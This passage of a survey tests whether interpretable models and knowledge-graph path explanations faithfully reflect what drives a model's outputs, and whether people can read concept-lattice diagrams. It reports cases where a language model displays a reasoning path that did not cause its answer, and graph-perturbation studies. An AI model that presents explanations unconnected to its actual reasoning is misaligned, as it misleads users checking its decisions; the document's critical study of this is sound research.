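The full version gave ten more correct answers, but it is only partly "intrinsically interpretable". A reader can follow how the links add up, but not why the network predicted each one. In a real lattice, a document lies below a concept only if it contains all the concept's keywords, and a program can check that without a network. A predicted link doesn't guarantee that the document contains those keywords.

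The explanations are still informative. For each subject, Parakal and Kuznetsov list the concept that contributed most to the test results. For food, its keywords are "cup", "inch" and "vegetable". For medicine, they are "medical" and "wvnvms", which looks like the name of a computer from the message headers. If so, the lattice reveals that the classifier was partly recognising where messages came from.

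### Networks wired like a lattice

Kuznetsov, Makhazhanov and Ushakov (2017), in *On Neural Network Architecture Based on Concept Lattices*, use the lattice as the plan of the network. Each neuron stands for a concept, and the connections follow the lines of the lattice diagram. They wanted to solve two problems with this design. A network with too many neurons tends to memorise its training data, and ordinary neurons have no meaning that a person could read. Azibi and colleagues describe an earlier system, CLANN, which builds a network from part of a lattice but handles only binary data with two classes.

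A full lattice would usually make far too large a network, so someone has to choose which concepts to keep. Zueva and Kuznetsov (2024) devote an article to how this choice affects performance. In a second paper from 2024, Kuznetsov and Zueva, in *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts*, also reduce the number of attributes beforehand. For bank data, their procedure works like this:

1. Group the attributes by meaning. Gender, marital status and number of dependents become "client personal information", while education and income go under "ability to repay".
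2. Sort the clients into clusters within each group, and use membership of a cluster as a new attribute.
3. Find the most stable concepts in the new table.
4. Treat each concept as a classifier on its own, and keep the ten with the best scores.
5. Connect the clusters to the ten concepts and these to the output, then train the weights.

The concepts here join attributes with "or", whereas those in the rest of this report use "and". In the credit table, one "or" concept would be "secondary education or low salary", which covers applicants 5, 6 and 8.

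Kuznetsov and Zueva compared the network with standard methods on three small data sets. The scores are weighted F1, and each is the best that the method reached, with or without the clustering step in the case of the standard methods:

| Data set | Lattice-shaped network | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mammography | 0.79 | 0.84 |

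The network did better on credit and worse on the other two. Kuznetsov and Zueva don't report repeated runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. They name TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, among the methods for comparison but leave it out of their results table, so the comparison doesn't show how well an unconstrained neural network would have done.

Before training, we can work out the network directly from the table. Each unit stands for a known set of clients, and each connection shows that one concept is more general than another. Parakal and Kuznetsov explain that the connections in the 2017 design can also be read in the opposite direction, as conditional probabilities. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors, but Kuznetsov and Zueva's procedure does not require the weights to keep these meanings.

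Suppose that after training, the unit for "secondary education or low salary" adds 6 for secondary education and 0.5 for a low salary, then subtracts 3. The network's sigmoid function converts the result to an activation between 0 and 1. A client with secondary education but not a low salary produces an activation of 0.95, while a client with a low salary but not secondary education produces 0.08. The unit keeps its label, but it now responds almost entirely to education. Kuznetsov and Zueva did not test whether their trained units still matched their concepts.

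The wiring does guarantee that a unit can't depend on an attribute if no chain of connections leads from that attribute to the unit. Grouping attributes weakens this guarantee. An input for a cluster of personal information mixes gender with marital status and dependents, so an auditor who wanted to rule out any influence of gender would have to rule out the influence of the whole group.

### The lattice as a training scaffold

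Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. It first predicts a list of named attributes for an image, then predicts the class from those attributes. (The "concepts" in the name are single attributes, not formal concepts.) An expert can correct an attribute and see whether the predicted class changes. Most of these models predict all the attributes together, just before the output. In June 2026, Vemuri and colleagues proposed using a lattice to spread the attributes across the network's layers, with general attributes in earlier layers and specific ones in later layers.

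They choose a few levels of their lattice of image classes and attributes. For each level, they merge the attributes of all its concepts into one list. They also give each class a group of similar classes. If one concept at a level covers dogs and cats and another covers cats and tigers, the group for cats is dogs, cats and tigers.

Next they match the lattice levels to stages of the network. At each stage they cluster the images and calculate the average number of classes per cluster. Clusters at early stages mix many classes, so these stages suit lattice levels whose concepts cover many classes. Each chosen stage then learns to predict its list of attributes and, from these, the group of classes.

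The groups narrow the choice step by step. In one example, whiskers and fur leave cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and "domesticated" then leaves cats and dogs. The network does this by multiplying each class's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the class's score at the previous stage. If the lion class scores 4 now but scored −3 at the previous stage, the multiplier is about 0.05 and the score drops to 0.19.

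The main experiments use only two levels, even for AwA2, whose lattice has 26 levels and more than 64,000 concepts. The merging does not preserve individual formal concepts, so no unit in the finished network represents one.

Vemuri and colleagues compared the method with ten other concept-based models. They also replaced the lattice with a two-level hierarchy that GPT-4 had written. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

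| Data set | Plain concept bottleneck | Best of the ten models | Lattice scaffold | GPT-4 hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| AwA2 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |

The scaffold beat the plain bottleneck on all three data sets, but the lattice was not essential, since the GPT-4 hierarchy did slightly better on two of them. On CIFAR100, a simpler variant that put all the lattice's attributes at the end of the network reached 82.4 per cent. Vemuri and colleagues also found that images of the same class grouped together more cleanly inside the scaffolded network. They treat this as evidence of interpretability, though it measures how well the network separates classes, not whether a person can understand the network.

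All ten competitors also have to work through named attributes, so the table doesn't show how much that requirement limits performance. Vemuri and colleagues acknowledge that it can, and their tuning experiments on ImageNet-100 give some idea of the effect. When they made training penalise wrong attributes ten times as heavily, the units matched their names better, with attribute accuracy rising from 88.5 to 92.6 per cent, but class accuracy fell from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent.

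### What a named unit carries

If a unit called "long red legs" also carries other information that helps to identify a stork, the explanation "it has long red legs" is incomplete. Researchers on concept bottlenecks call this *information leakage*. Leakage is likely with Vemuri and colleagues' data because the attributes are assigned to classes rather than individual images. Every picture of a white stork is labelled as showing long red legs and a sky, even if neither is visible. Recognising storks may be the easiest way for a unit to match these labels.

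The labels can also be wrong or odd. GPT-3's attributes for ImageNet-100 describe the electric ray as both a fish and a mammal. A Komodo dragon's attributes include a keeper, a cage and a heat lamp.

Accuracy also depends on how the attributes and classes are trained. Vemuri and colleagues normally train them jointly, which gave 91.9 per cent on ImageNet-100. Accuracy fell to 86.7 per cent when they trained the attributes first and the classes afterwards, and to 77.5 per cent when they trained the two independently. In independent training, the class predictor usually learns from the true attributes, so it can't learn to use any extra information in the predicted ones. Vemuri and colleagues blame the loss on accumulated errors and a lack of coordination between the stages, but leakage in the joint model would produce the same pattern. Until someone separates these causes, we can't treat 91.9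 per cent as the accuracy of a model that reasons only from the meanings of its attributes.

Vemuri and colleagues test for leakage by switching off a random 1 per cent of the attributes. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 60.6 per cent with the lattice, but only from 91.5 to 89.2 per cent with the GPT-4 hierarchy. They conclude that the lattice version doesn't leak but the GPT-4 version does, because its accuracy hardly depends on the missing attributes.

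This conclusion is doubtful. A small drop may be harmless, because a bird with a beak and wings is recognisable without "feathers". The large drop is also strange. One per cent of 700 attributes is seven, and an average class has only 18 of the 700, so in about five cases out of six none of the seven would belong to the class in the picture. For accuracy to fall by 31 points, the classifier must depend heavily on its scores for attributes that the class lacks. In Vemuri and colleagues' formulas, the class predictor receives these raw scores, not yes-or-no answers, and the scores can carry a lot of extra information.

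Passing on only the yes-or-no outputs would limit the leakage but not end it, because a "sky" unit that outputs yes for every stork, indoors or out, still reveals the class.

The experiments with corrections are better evidence for the design. Vemuri and colleagues took misclassified images, changed some of the attribute values, and ran the rest of the network from there. Changes at the stage where the network had dropped the right class fixed more errors than changes at the last stage. Across the whole test set, supplying true values for general attributes gave the largest gain in accuracy per correction. The output therefore depends on these units in roughly the way you would expect from their names.

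### How much there is to read

Even if every unit meant what its name says, a person would still have to read the explanation. The amount varies enormously:

| Classifier | In the whole model | For one decision |
|---|---|---|
| JSM, credit | 5 hypotheses | 0 to 2 that fit |
| JSM, birds | 10 hypotheses | 4 that fit the aardvark |
| Document classifier | 4,916 concepts | up to 4,916 links |
| Lattice-shaped network | 10 concept units | up to 10 activations and their weights |
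| Lattice scaffold, ImageNet-100 | 700 attributes at the last stage | 700 scores, about 18 for attributes of the class |

The difference in effort is larger than the difference in counts. A JSM hypothesis that fits is a reason by itself, and the reader only has to compare it with the applicant. A score of 0.7 for "a long beak" means little until the reader knows its weight for each class and how the other 699 scores compare. A program could show only the largest contributions, but that would hide the many small ones that may have decided the case.

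Even short rules become hard to survey when there are many. To confirm applicant 9's + classification, a reader has to check that "high salary" fits and that none of the three hypotheses for − does. Checking three takes a few seconds, but with several thousand the reader would have to trust the program's finding that no opposing rule applies.

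## Tests of knowledge-graph paths as explanations

A path through a knowledge graph takes seconds to read, unlike several thousand rules or 700 attribute scores. Systems display paths as reasons for the facts they predict, the films they recommend and the answers they give. But a path that exists in the graph may not support the output, or may support it without having caused it. A program can check that a path exists by looking up each link. To find out whether the path caused the output, researchers have to change the graph or the model and see what happens.

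### How a path comes to stand beside an output

Knowledge graphs are rarely complete, and *link prediction* is the task of guessing the missing facts. Embedding models do this by learning a vector for every entity and relation from the facts already in the graph. TransE, one of the simplest, scores a fact by how close the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector lies to the second entity's vector. Suppose that training has put Ann at (1, 0), "guaranteed by" at (0, 1) and Bo at (1, 1):

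(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0)

The distance is zero, the best possible score, so the model predicts that Bo guarantees Ann. If Cy's vector is (1, 3), his distance is 2 and he ranks lower.

A second program might find that Ann works for Kim and that Kim is married to Bo, and print this path under the prediction. The formula doesn't use any path, so the distance would still be zero if both links were deleted after training. The links could have affected the prediction earlier, when training moved the vectors to fit the known facts, but showing this would require separate evidence.

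*Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) describes a search of this kind. It judges a path by how many similar structures the graph contains, such as other borrowers whose employer's spouse guarantees their loan. Many similar cases make the predicted fact more credible. However, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi point out in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering* that the method analyses the graph instead of the model's behaviour.

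Recommender systems also compare vectors, one for the user and one for the item, but many of them use the graph to calculate those vectors. They give each neighbouring item or relation an *attention weight*, which determines how much it contributes. The explanation shows the parts of the graph with the highest weights, such as the link from a film to its director. But a high weight doesn't show that the recommendation would change if the link had a different label.

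A program that uses a language model either retrieves paths and adds them to the model's input or has the model write a path before its answer. In both cases, the model can still answer from memory. *RouterKGQA* (2026) avoids this by turning the path into a database query and returning the query's result. The answer therefore depends on the path, but a language model still chooses the path, and readers can't see why.

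### Deleting facts and retraining

Kelpie, a framework for explaining link predictions, looks for the training facts that made a prediction possible. For the prediction that Bo guarantees Ann, it works roughly like this:

1. Collect the known facts about Ann and keep the 20 whose other entity is closest to Bo in the graph.
2. Make a copy of Ann that lacks one or more of these facts, and train a new vector for the copy.
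3. Compare the prediction's score for Ann with its score for the copy. If the score drops far enough, the missing facts are a *necessary* explanation.

Kelpie can also look for a *sufficient* explanation by adding facts to other people for whom the model didn't predict Bo and checking whether it now does. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) notes that an explanation can have up to four facts. These needn't form a path to Bo, since they are all about Ann.

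In 2024 Barile and colleagues tested Kelpie with three embedding models on samples of two large knowledge graphs, DBpedia and YAGO. For each model they took 100 predictions that the model had got right, deleted all the facts in Kelpie's necessary explanations, and retrained the model. The percentages show how many of the predictions the retrained model no longer ranked first:

| Model | DBpedia, small sample | DBpedia, large sample | YAGO sample |
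|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 93% | 69% | 48% |
| ConvE | 42% | 60% | 39% |
| ComplEx | 98% | 82% | 65% |

This is much better evidence than a path search, because the model's output changed when the facts were deleted. But the figures may make the explanations look better than they are. In the small DBpedia sample, 91 of the 100 TransE predictions were about entities with fewer than five known facts, so deleting up to four of them could leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. Barile and colleagues don't report what happens after deleting the same number of facts at random.

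A faithful explanation of this kind can be a poor argument for the predicted fact. ComplEx correctly predicted that the actress Gabourey Sidibe is American, and Kelpie explained the prediction by her roles in the series *Empire* and the films *Top Five* and *White Bird in a Blizzard*. All three works have links to the United States in the graph. But many foreign actors appear in American films, and a reader of the explanation can see how the model might wrongly predict that they are American.

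Barile and colleagues also built a successor to Kelpie that prefers facts about entities of similar types and can group facts. With grouping, Sidibe's explanation becomes six films and a series. The preference for similar types raised ConvE's figure on the large DBpedia sample from 60 to 91 per cent but lowered TransE's from 69 to 64. Grouping also improved many of the results. However, a group can contain many more facts than Kelpie's explanation, and deleting more facts would probably do more damage even if the groups were arbitrary.

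Deletion can also miss a real cause when another fact is enough for the prediction by itself. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) therefore uses a simpler method with two tests. The first removes one aspect that two entities share and checks whether the predicted relation changes. The second keeps only that aspect and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

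Another option is to compare an explanation with reasons already known to be correct. *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* (2021) introduced a data set for this, FrenchRoyalty-200k, in which a prediction can have several correct explanations. For example, two people might be siblings through their mother or through their father. Users scored each explanation according to their understanding of it, and these scores determine how much credit a method gets for finding it. Because the benchmark measures whether a method finds a good reason for the fact, a method would lose points for faithfully reporting a bad reason if that was why the model had predicted the fact.

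### Destroying the graph's meaning

If a model reasons with a graph as people would, it should do worse when the graph becomes nonsense. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this on two question-answering models and two recommender systems. They trained each model with the original graph, froze it, corrupted the whole graph, and measured performance again. They used five kinds of corruption:

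- swap the relations of randomly chosen pairs of links
- replace each relation with the least plausible one
- redirect each link to an entity that wasn't a neighbour before
- delete all but ten links
- let a program learn which relations to replace, with a reward for keeping the model's performance high while making the facts implausible

For example, the original graph linked "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym, which helps answer a question about someone who chose not to print his cards. The learned replacement changed the link to mean that "print" does not desire "handwritten".

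The results below are for the question-answering model MHGRN and the recommender RippleNet. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers. The other two give AUC, the chance that the system ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 91.3 |
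| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 67.3 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced | 52.2 | 67.6 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Links redirected | 52.2 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 93.4 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 46.0 | 90.2 |
| Learned replacement | 55.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 97.3 |

On OpenBookQA, the model scored 6 points higher than a model without a graph, but it lost only 0.4 points when almost every link was removed. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from facts that the model looked up while answering, although a path displayed beside an answer would suggest that it did. Perhaps training with a graph improved the part of the model that reads the text.

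On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple corruptions wiped out the gain, so the model depended on the graph there. The learned replacement kept 2.1 of the 3.8 points gained. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the graph as a person would, which seems right, since a person could do little with the altered facts. The model may still use those facts, because the learned program was rewarded for keeping the answers right and may have produced nonsense that steers this particular model.

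Changing the relation labels barely affected RippleNet's scores, but redirecting or removing links lowered them. The scores seem to depend on which entities are connected, not on how the connections are labelled. If RippleNet recommends a film because of a shared director, the score would probably be much the same if the graph called that person the composer. The other recommender, KGCN, was even less sensitive to changes in the graph. With random neighbours for every entity, its AUC on MovieLens was 96.2, compared with 96.6 for the original graph.

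These are averages, and a model can keep its accuracy while some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. Raman and colleagues don't report how many individual outputs changed. A drop isn't conclusive either, because a frozen model may do badly on a corrupted graph just because it never saw one like it in training. Still, a system whose average performance survives the destruction of its graph gives users little reason to trust the paths it displays. (Three raters also found few of the paths usable, even those from the original graph.)

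### Restricting language models to real paths

Language models can invent links as well as misuse real ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, prevent invented links while the model is writing. Their program first collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question. As the model writes, the program blocks any next piece of text that wouldn't continue one of those paths. Once the path is complete, the model writes a provisional answer without this restriction. It produces ten paths this way, each with its own answer, and a second, general-purpose model reads them and writes the final answer.

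Luo and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the path exists in the graph, and they measure this only for correctly answered questions. With the restriction, the figure is 100 per cent, as the design guarantees. Without it, only 48.1 per cent of the correct answers to the complex questions of CWQ came with a real path, but the share of questions answered correctly was almost the same. Luo and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted model's reasoning can't be trusted. The result also shows that on CWQ the restriction did little to produce correct answers and mainly made the paths given with them look better. On the simpler questions of WebQSP, accuracy fell without the restriction, so real paths appear to have helped there.

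In one of their examples, the question is where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. The unrestricted model wrote a path that gave Tampa as his birthplace, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so it evidently didn't get the answer from its path. With the restriction, both the path and the answer gave Mobile. The first attempt suggests that the model would have answered "Mobile" whatever the path, so the second path may not explain the answer, even though it looks as if it does.

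A real path can also fail to support the answer. Asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the restricted model followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is the correct answer, but people can have a child together without being married. Ferguson is also Thomas's parent, so the model needed something besides the path to choose between them.

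Training may encourage such detours. Luo and colleagues trained their path-writing model on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its answer. But *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) shows that a shortest path needn't make sense as a reason. Its examples include two paths from Tupac Shakur to the film *Gridlock'd*, one through a role he played and the other through a song on which he is a featured artist. Both paths are real, but only the first shows that he acted in the film.

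Sometimes a path covers only part of the question. If we ask which homeowner guarantees Ann, the link to Bo is relevant, but it doesn't show that he owns a home. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) lists such incomplete checks among the typical failures of graph-guided systems. The most common failure was an early wrong turn that made the right path hard to recover.

A language model can have the right path and still fail to produce the complete correct answer. *Reward on Path* (2026) examined the questions that its system did not answer perfectly, which were 30 per cent of WebQSP and 46 per cent of CWQ. The system had generated the reference path for more than half of them (57.6 per cent on WebQSP and 51.5 per cent on CWQ).

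### Does the answer depend on the path?

In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) prevent the model from answering independently of its path. At each entity, the program lists the links that lead onward, and the model can only choose one or stop. The entity where the model stops is its answer. Hernandez and colleagues tested eight models with roughly four to eight billion parameters and measured how many links one would have to add, remove or replace to turn each path into the reference path.

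All eight models could follow only links that exist in the graph, but their accuracy on single-answer questions from the MQuAKE data set ranged from 17 to 89 per cent. On a small graph of family relations, Ministral 3 found the right person more often than Gemma 4 (94 against 91 per cent), but Gemma's paths were closer to the reference, differing from it by an average of 0.16 changes against 0.21. A program that was given the right answers and took the shortest route to one of them was 2.1 changes away. Reaching the right entity is therefore weak evidence that a system took the intended route.

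They then gave the three best models a more typical system, which searches the graph, discards unpromising paths and lets the model write its answer freely. These are the percentages of correct results on the MQuAKE questions when the system kept one path at a time:

| Model | Endpoint, choosing links only | Endpoint, with search | Written answer, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.8 | 28.9 | 41.2 |
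| Ministral 3 | 89.4 | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 | 82.4 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

With search, Ministral wrote the right answer on at least 18 per cent of all questions even though its path ended at the wrong entity. This figure is the gap between the last two columns. Some of these paths may have passed through the right entity and gone one link too far, so the model may not have answered from memory. But a user would still see a path that leads somewhere other than the answer. Larger models would probably choose links better, but they also remember more facts, so a right answer is weaker evidence that they used the path.

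In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much systems depend on the facts they are given by removing some of them. They gave 13 systems the same 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant facts, then removed up to 30 per cent of the facts. The systems included trained graph models, language models that search the graph in steps, and language models that read the facts as text. Removing facts next to the answer, or one link away from it, reduced every system's F1 score, by 10.3 to 21.3 points out of 100. Removing the same share at random reduced scores by 1.9 to 12.1 points.

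So the answers depend on the graph, but this doesn't show that the systems follow paths through it. Facts next to the answer contain its name, so a model that has lost all of them can no longer copy the name from its input. Removing facts that touched the question's entity but not the answer had little effect on most systems, and it raised one system's score by 24.1 points. Such facts are often distractions, but some are needed to reach the answer, and the averages don't separate the two cases. For example, on a question about where Ann's guarantor lives, the removed facts would include the link from Ann to her guarantor, Bo, without which there is no path from Ann to the answer.

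Other recent work tries to trace where each answer came from. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) divides answers into those that come entirely from operations on the graph, those for which the language model had to choose among the graph's results, and those the model gave from memory. This is possible because the program controls the operations and can detect when it has passed the decision to the model. *KG-TRACES* (2025) has the model mark which of its claims come from the graph. A judge who saw the supplied paths found support for 81 per cent of those claims, though some of the supported claims may already have been in the model's memory.

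A more direct test changes a step and measures the effect on the answer. For reasoning written in ordinary language, *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step with a false statement and calculates

log p(answer | original steps) − log p(answer | changed steps)

where p is the probability that the model gives its original answer to the question. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. If it stays at 0.9, the score is zero and the step made no difference. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) applies the same idea to knowledge graphs by altering parts of the retrieved paths to find out which of them affect the output.

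One could change JaMarcus Russell's birthplace in the graph from Mobile to Tampa and ask the model again. A model that relies on the path should now answer "Tampa". If it still answers "Mobile", it is right about Russell but did not rely on the path. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Hernandez and colleagues report such a test.

### Missing and false facts

The benefit of restricting a model to real paths depends on the quality of the graph. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes more generally that if a restriction excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer, the model can't produce one. If nobody had recorded Bo's guarantee, Luo and colleagues' program would block the correct path from Ann to Bo and leave only other real paths, such as the one through her employer. Their final model could still name Bo from memory, but every path it could cite would be irrelevant.

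*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that a missing path is not evidence against a fact, because the graph may be incomplete. Even a complete graph doesn't help if the program fails to retrieve the right part. *PathMind* (2025) reports a wrong answer that the system gave because it lacked the path from Dennis Daugaard to South Dakota, where he was governor.

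Some systems fill gaps in the graph themselves. According to *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), asking a language model to supply the missing facts risks invented evidence. Its system instead uses entity-type statistics and knowledge-graph embeddings to propose missing links, and the language model selects among them. It did better on incomplete graphs than comparable methods, with several language models. But the proposed links have the same problem as those from TransE, because the only direct explanation for them is that some vectors lie close together.

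The reader also needs to know whether a filled-in link has a source. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes important facts from a graph, has systems restore them from text, and measures separately whether each restored fact matches a deleted one and whether a passage supports it. Outside an experiment, nobody has the list of deleted facts, so a user can check only the passage. If there is no supporting passage, she can't tell a correct link from a guess.

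False facts, by contrast, produce complete paths. They can enter a graph when a language model builds it from documents, as with Ann's letter about Bo. *TRIAGE* (2026) warns that common systems that use such graphs cannot detect errors at the stage where they arise, so the errors go unnoticed until they lead to wrong answers. One error can affect many answers, since every later question draws on the same graph. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) found that small changes to the source texts can distort the extracted entities and relations and mislead the system on a broad range of questions. If the graph wrongly records Bo as a homeowner, a program that permits only recorded links will let the model cite his home ownership and stop it from writing that he rents.

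## Experiments on whether people can read the diagrams

A loan officer who knows that Bo rents his house can catch the false entry in the graph if she reads it correctly. A short path in a knowledge graph is easy to read because it is almost like a sentence. A line diagram has its own rules, and only a few small experiments have tested whether people can follow them.

### Up for attributes, down for applicants

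The lattice of the four original loan applicants has eight concepts, and its line diagram looks like this:

```
                        top
                    /         \
         steady income          \
           /      \               \
    approved     owns home    prior default
       B   \      /     \       /     D
               A            C
                 \        /
                   bottom
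```

The letters are applicants and the other labels are attributes. An ordinary drawing would have plain points in place of "top" and "bottom".

To find C's attributes, we follow every line upward from C. One line leads to "owns home" and then to "steady income", and the other leads to "prior default", so C has exactly these three attributes. To find everyone with a steady income, we follow every line down from that label and reach A, B and C. We can't change direction partway. A reader who goes up from C to "prior default" and then down to D has found someone who shares an attribute with C, but D neither owns a home nor has a steady income.

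People who are used to folders on a computer may take the diagram for a tree, in which every item has a single parent. They would find C under "owns home" and miss the default. The line between "approved" and "steady income" means that every approved applicant has a steady income. Someone who takes the diagram for a flow chart could read that line downward, as a step from a steady income to a loan, but C has a steady income and got no loan. Readers may also look only at the nearest letter and conclude that the bank approved B alone, although A, further down the same line, was approved too.

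### What a mail program can show

The program Mail-Sleuth displayed the contents of a person's mailbox as a line diagram. In *Concept lattices for information visualization*, Eklund, Ducrou and Brawn (2004) used it for what they call a first attempt to test whether novices can read such diagrams. They put the program through usability testing at the Access Testing Centre and changed its design in response. Their results suggest that, "with some adjustments", novices can read line diagrams without a specialised background in mathematics or computer science.

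That result concerns a diagram that its designers had adjusted for one purpose and built into a program. Usability tests measure whether people can complete tasks with the software, and they may do so while only partly understanding the diagram. For example, if a program lists the right applicants whenever a user clicks on an attribute, she can click on "approved" and get the correct answer, A and B, even if she doesn't know why A belongs there.

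Domingo and Eklund (2005), in *Evaluation of concept lattices in a web-based mail browser*, took the same approach with 16 university students and a web-based variant called Mail-Strainer. They reasoned that, to the extent that the program implements concept lattices authentically, evaluating it can support conclusions about how well novices interpret line diagrams. The inference from the program to the notation is the weak step, because it credits the diagram with any help the program gives.

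Priss (2017), in *Learning Thresholds in Formal Concept Analysis*, objects that the 2004 test focused more on the usability of the software than on whether users had a mathematically correct understanding of lattices. She therefore sees no conflict between its result and her suspicion that people without mathematical training need a lot of time and motivation to learn the method.

### Lattice, tree and graph compared

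*Query-Based Multicontexts for Knowledge Base Browsing* (Tane, Cimiano and Hitzler, 2006) compared the line diagram of a lattice with a two-level tree and a network of linked items. The evaluation showed 18 academics data about the projects, staff and publications of a research institute in Karlsruhe. Each person answered three questions, one with each display, so six people answered each question with each display.

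People were fastest on average with the lattice, and they made the fewest errors with it. The percentages are the significance levels of the differences in time. At the 5 per cent level, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one experiment in twenty if the displays were equally fast.

| Task | Lattice against tree | Lattice against network |
|---|---|---|
| Select the projects that two research groups carry out together | 5% | 5% |
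| Select the publications of the one author who shares none with the others | 10% | 5% |
| Select the publications with at least two of three named authors | 10% | 5% |

Tane and colleagues conclude that novices can read lattices with minimal training, but the tasks suited the lattice. In the loan diagram, the equivalent of the first task would be finding everyone with both a home and a prior default. We follow the lines down from both labels until they meet at C. In a tree that lists the applicants under each attribute, we would have to compare two lists. The tree and the network also required more interaction with the program, so the lattice was probably faster partly because it needed less mouse work. Tane and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were cumbersome in the other displays and don't represent everything people do with such data.

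The training was also uneven. Everyone got a very short course in reading lattices and three practice questions with a lattice, but only one practice question with the network and none with the tree, which Tane and colleagues assumed people already knew. They had added the practice because untrained users in a preliminary evaluation had difficulty with the lattice and usually did much better with the tree.

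That preliminary finding may be the more important one for the use of lattices in AI, because a customer who gets a line diagram with a bank's decision will have had no practice questions. The 18 participants were also hardly typical novices, since all of them had already heard of formal concept analysis, and Tane et al. thank them as colleagues.

### What seventy students got wrong

Priss looked for existing research on how people learn to use line diagrams and found none. Her evidence comes from a course for 70 first-year computer science students. The last two sessions, each an hour and a half long, covered ordered sets and lattices. The students submitted exercises and questions before every session, and the lecturer noted what they found difficult.

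The main source of error was students' familiarity with vectors, the arrows that German pupils learn to add and measure at school. Students said the diagram seemed to lack a coordinate system. When asked how several points were ordered, one student used a ruler to measure the distances. In a line diagram, the order depends only on which points the lines connect, not on the lines' length or angle.

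Students also asked about "levels", which aren't well defined in a lattice because they depend on whether we count from the top or the bottom. In the loan diagram, "prior default" is level with "steady income" if we count from the top, since both are one step down, but level with "approved" if we count from the bottom, since both are two steps up.

As soon as the class reached concept lattices, students also asked what the top and bottom points are for and why some points have no label. In the loan diagram, the top stands for all four applicants and the bottom for none. Students also asked how two points are related if there is a path between them but no direct line. Someone checking a decision who looks only at direct lines will not see that C has a steady income.

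The students did best with diagrams of divisors, in which a line leads up from one number to another that it divides. They could find the greatest common divisor of 6 and 10 by following the lines down to 2. But Priss points out that they could also calculate it and then look for a 2 in the diagram, so a right answer didn't prove they had read the lines. The students found it harder to apply the skill to other lattices. Some students, perhaps those with a form of dyslexia, had to trace the lines with a finger.

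Most students who passed the course got at least 75 per cent on the exam question about ordered sets and lattices. Priss concludes that people can learn to interpret the diagrams correctly after some reading, instruction and exercises. Her figure leaves out students who failed the course. Her account of the mistakes comes from teaching notes and doesn't count how many students made each one, so it is good evidence that intelligent beginners make these mistakes but weak evidence of how often.

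The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tane and colleagues showed that people with a little practice can pick out the right items, and both they and Priss saw untrained readers struggle. It is still unclear how much practice people need to draw correct conclusions from an unfamiliar lattice without software. Priss recalls that in the 1990s Wille's research group gave non-mathematicians workshops of at least three hours, which began with the participants building lattices from tables by hand.

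### Layout and size

Line diagrams are usually drawn in layers from top to bottom, with as much symmetry and as few crossing lines as possible. Eklund and Villerd (2010), in *A survey of hybrid representations of concept lattices in conceptual knowledge processing*, describe these conventions and add that mathematicians frown on departures from them. The layers make the drawing tidy, but readers may also think the layers mean something. In the drawing above, "prior default" is in the same layer as "approved", but it could be drawn in the same layer as "steady income" without changing the diagram's content.

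Some newer drawings give height a meaning. *Visualization of Statistical Information in Concept Lattice Diagrams* (Klimpke and Rudolph, 2021) places each point so that its height shows how many objects the concept has. "Steady income", with three applicants, would have to be higher than "prior default", with two. This adds useful information, but readers who have just learned to ignore height need to be told that it now has a meaning.

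In *Alternative Diagrams for Concept Lattices*, Priss argues that untrained people find Euler diagrams easier to read than line diagrams. In an Euler diagram, each attribute is a closed shape and the objects lie inside the shapes. For the loan data, the shape for "approved" would lie within the shape for "steady income", so the reader would see that every approved applicant has a steady income without having to learn which way to follow a line. The argument is plausible, but Priss supports it only with worked examples and her teaching experience, and reports no comparison between readers. She also says that, without nesting one diagram inside another, the method is feasible only for fairly small lattices, mostly those shaped like a tree or a crown.

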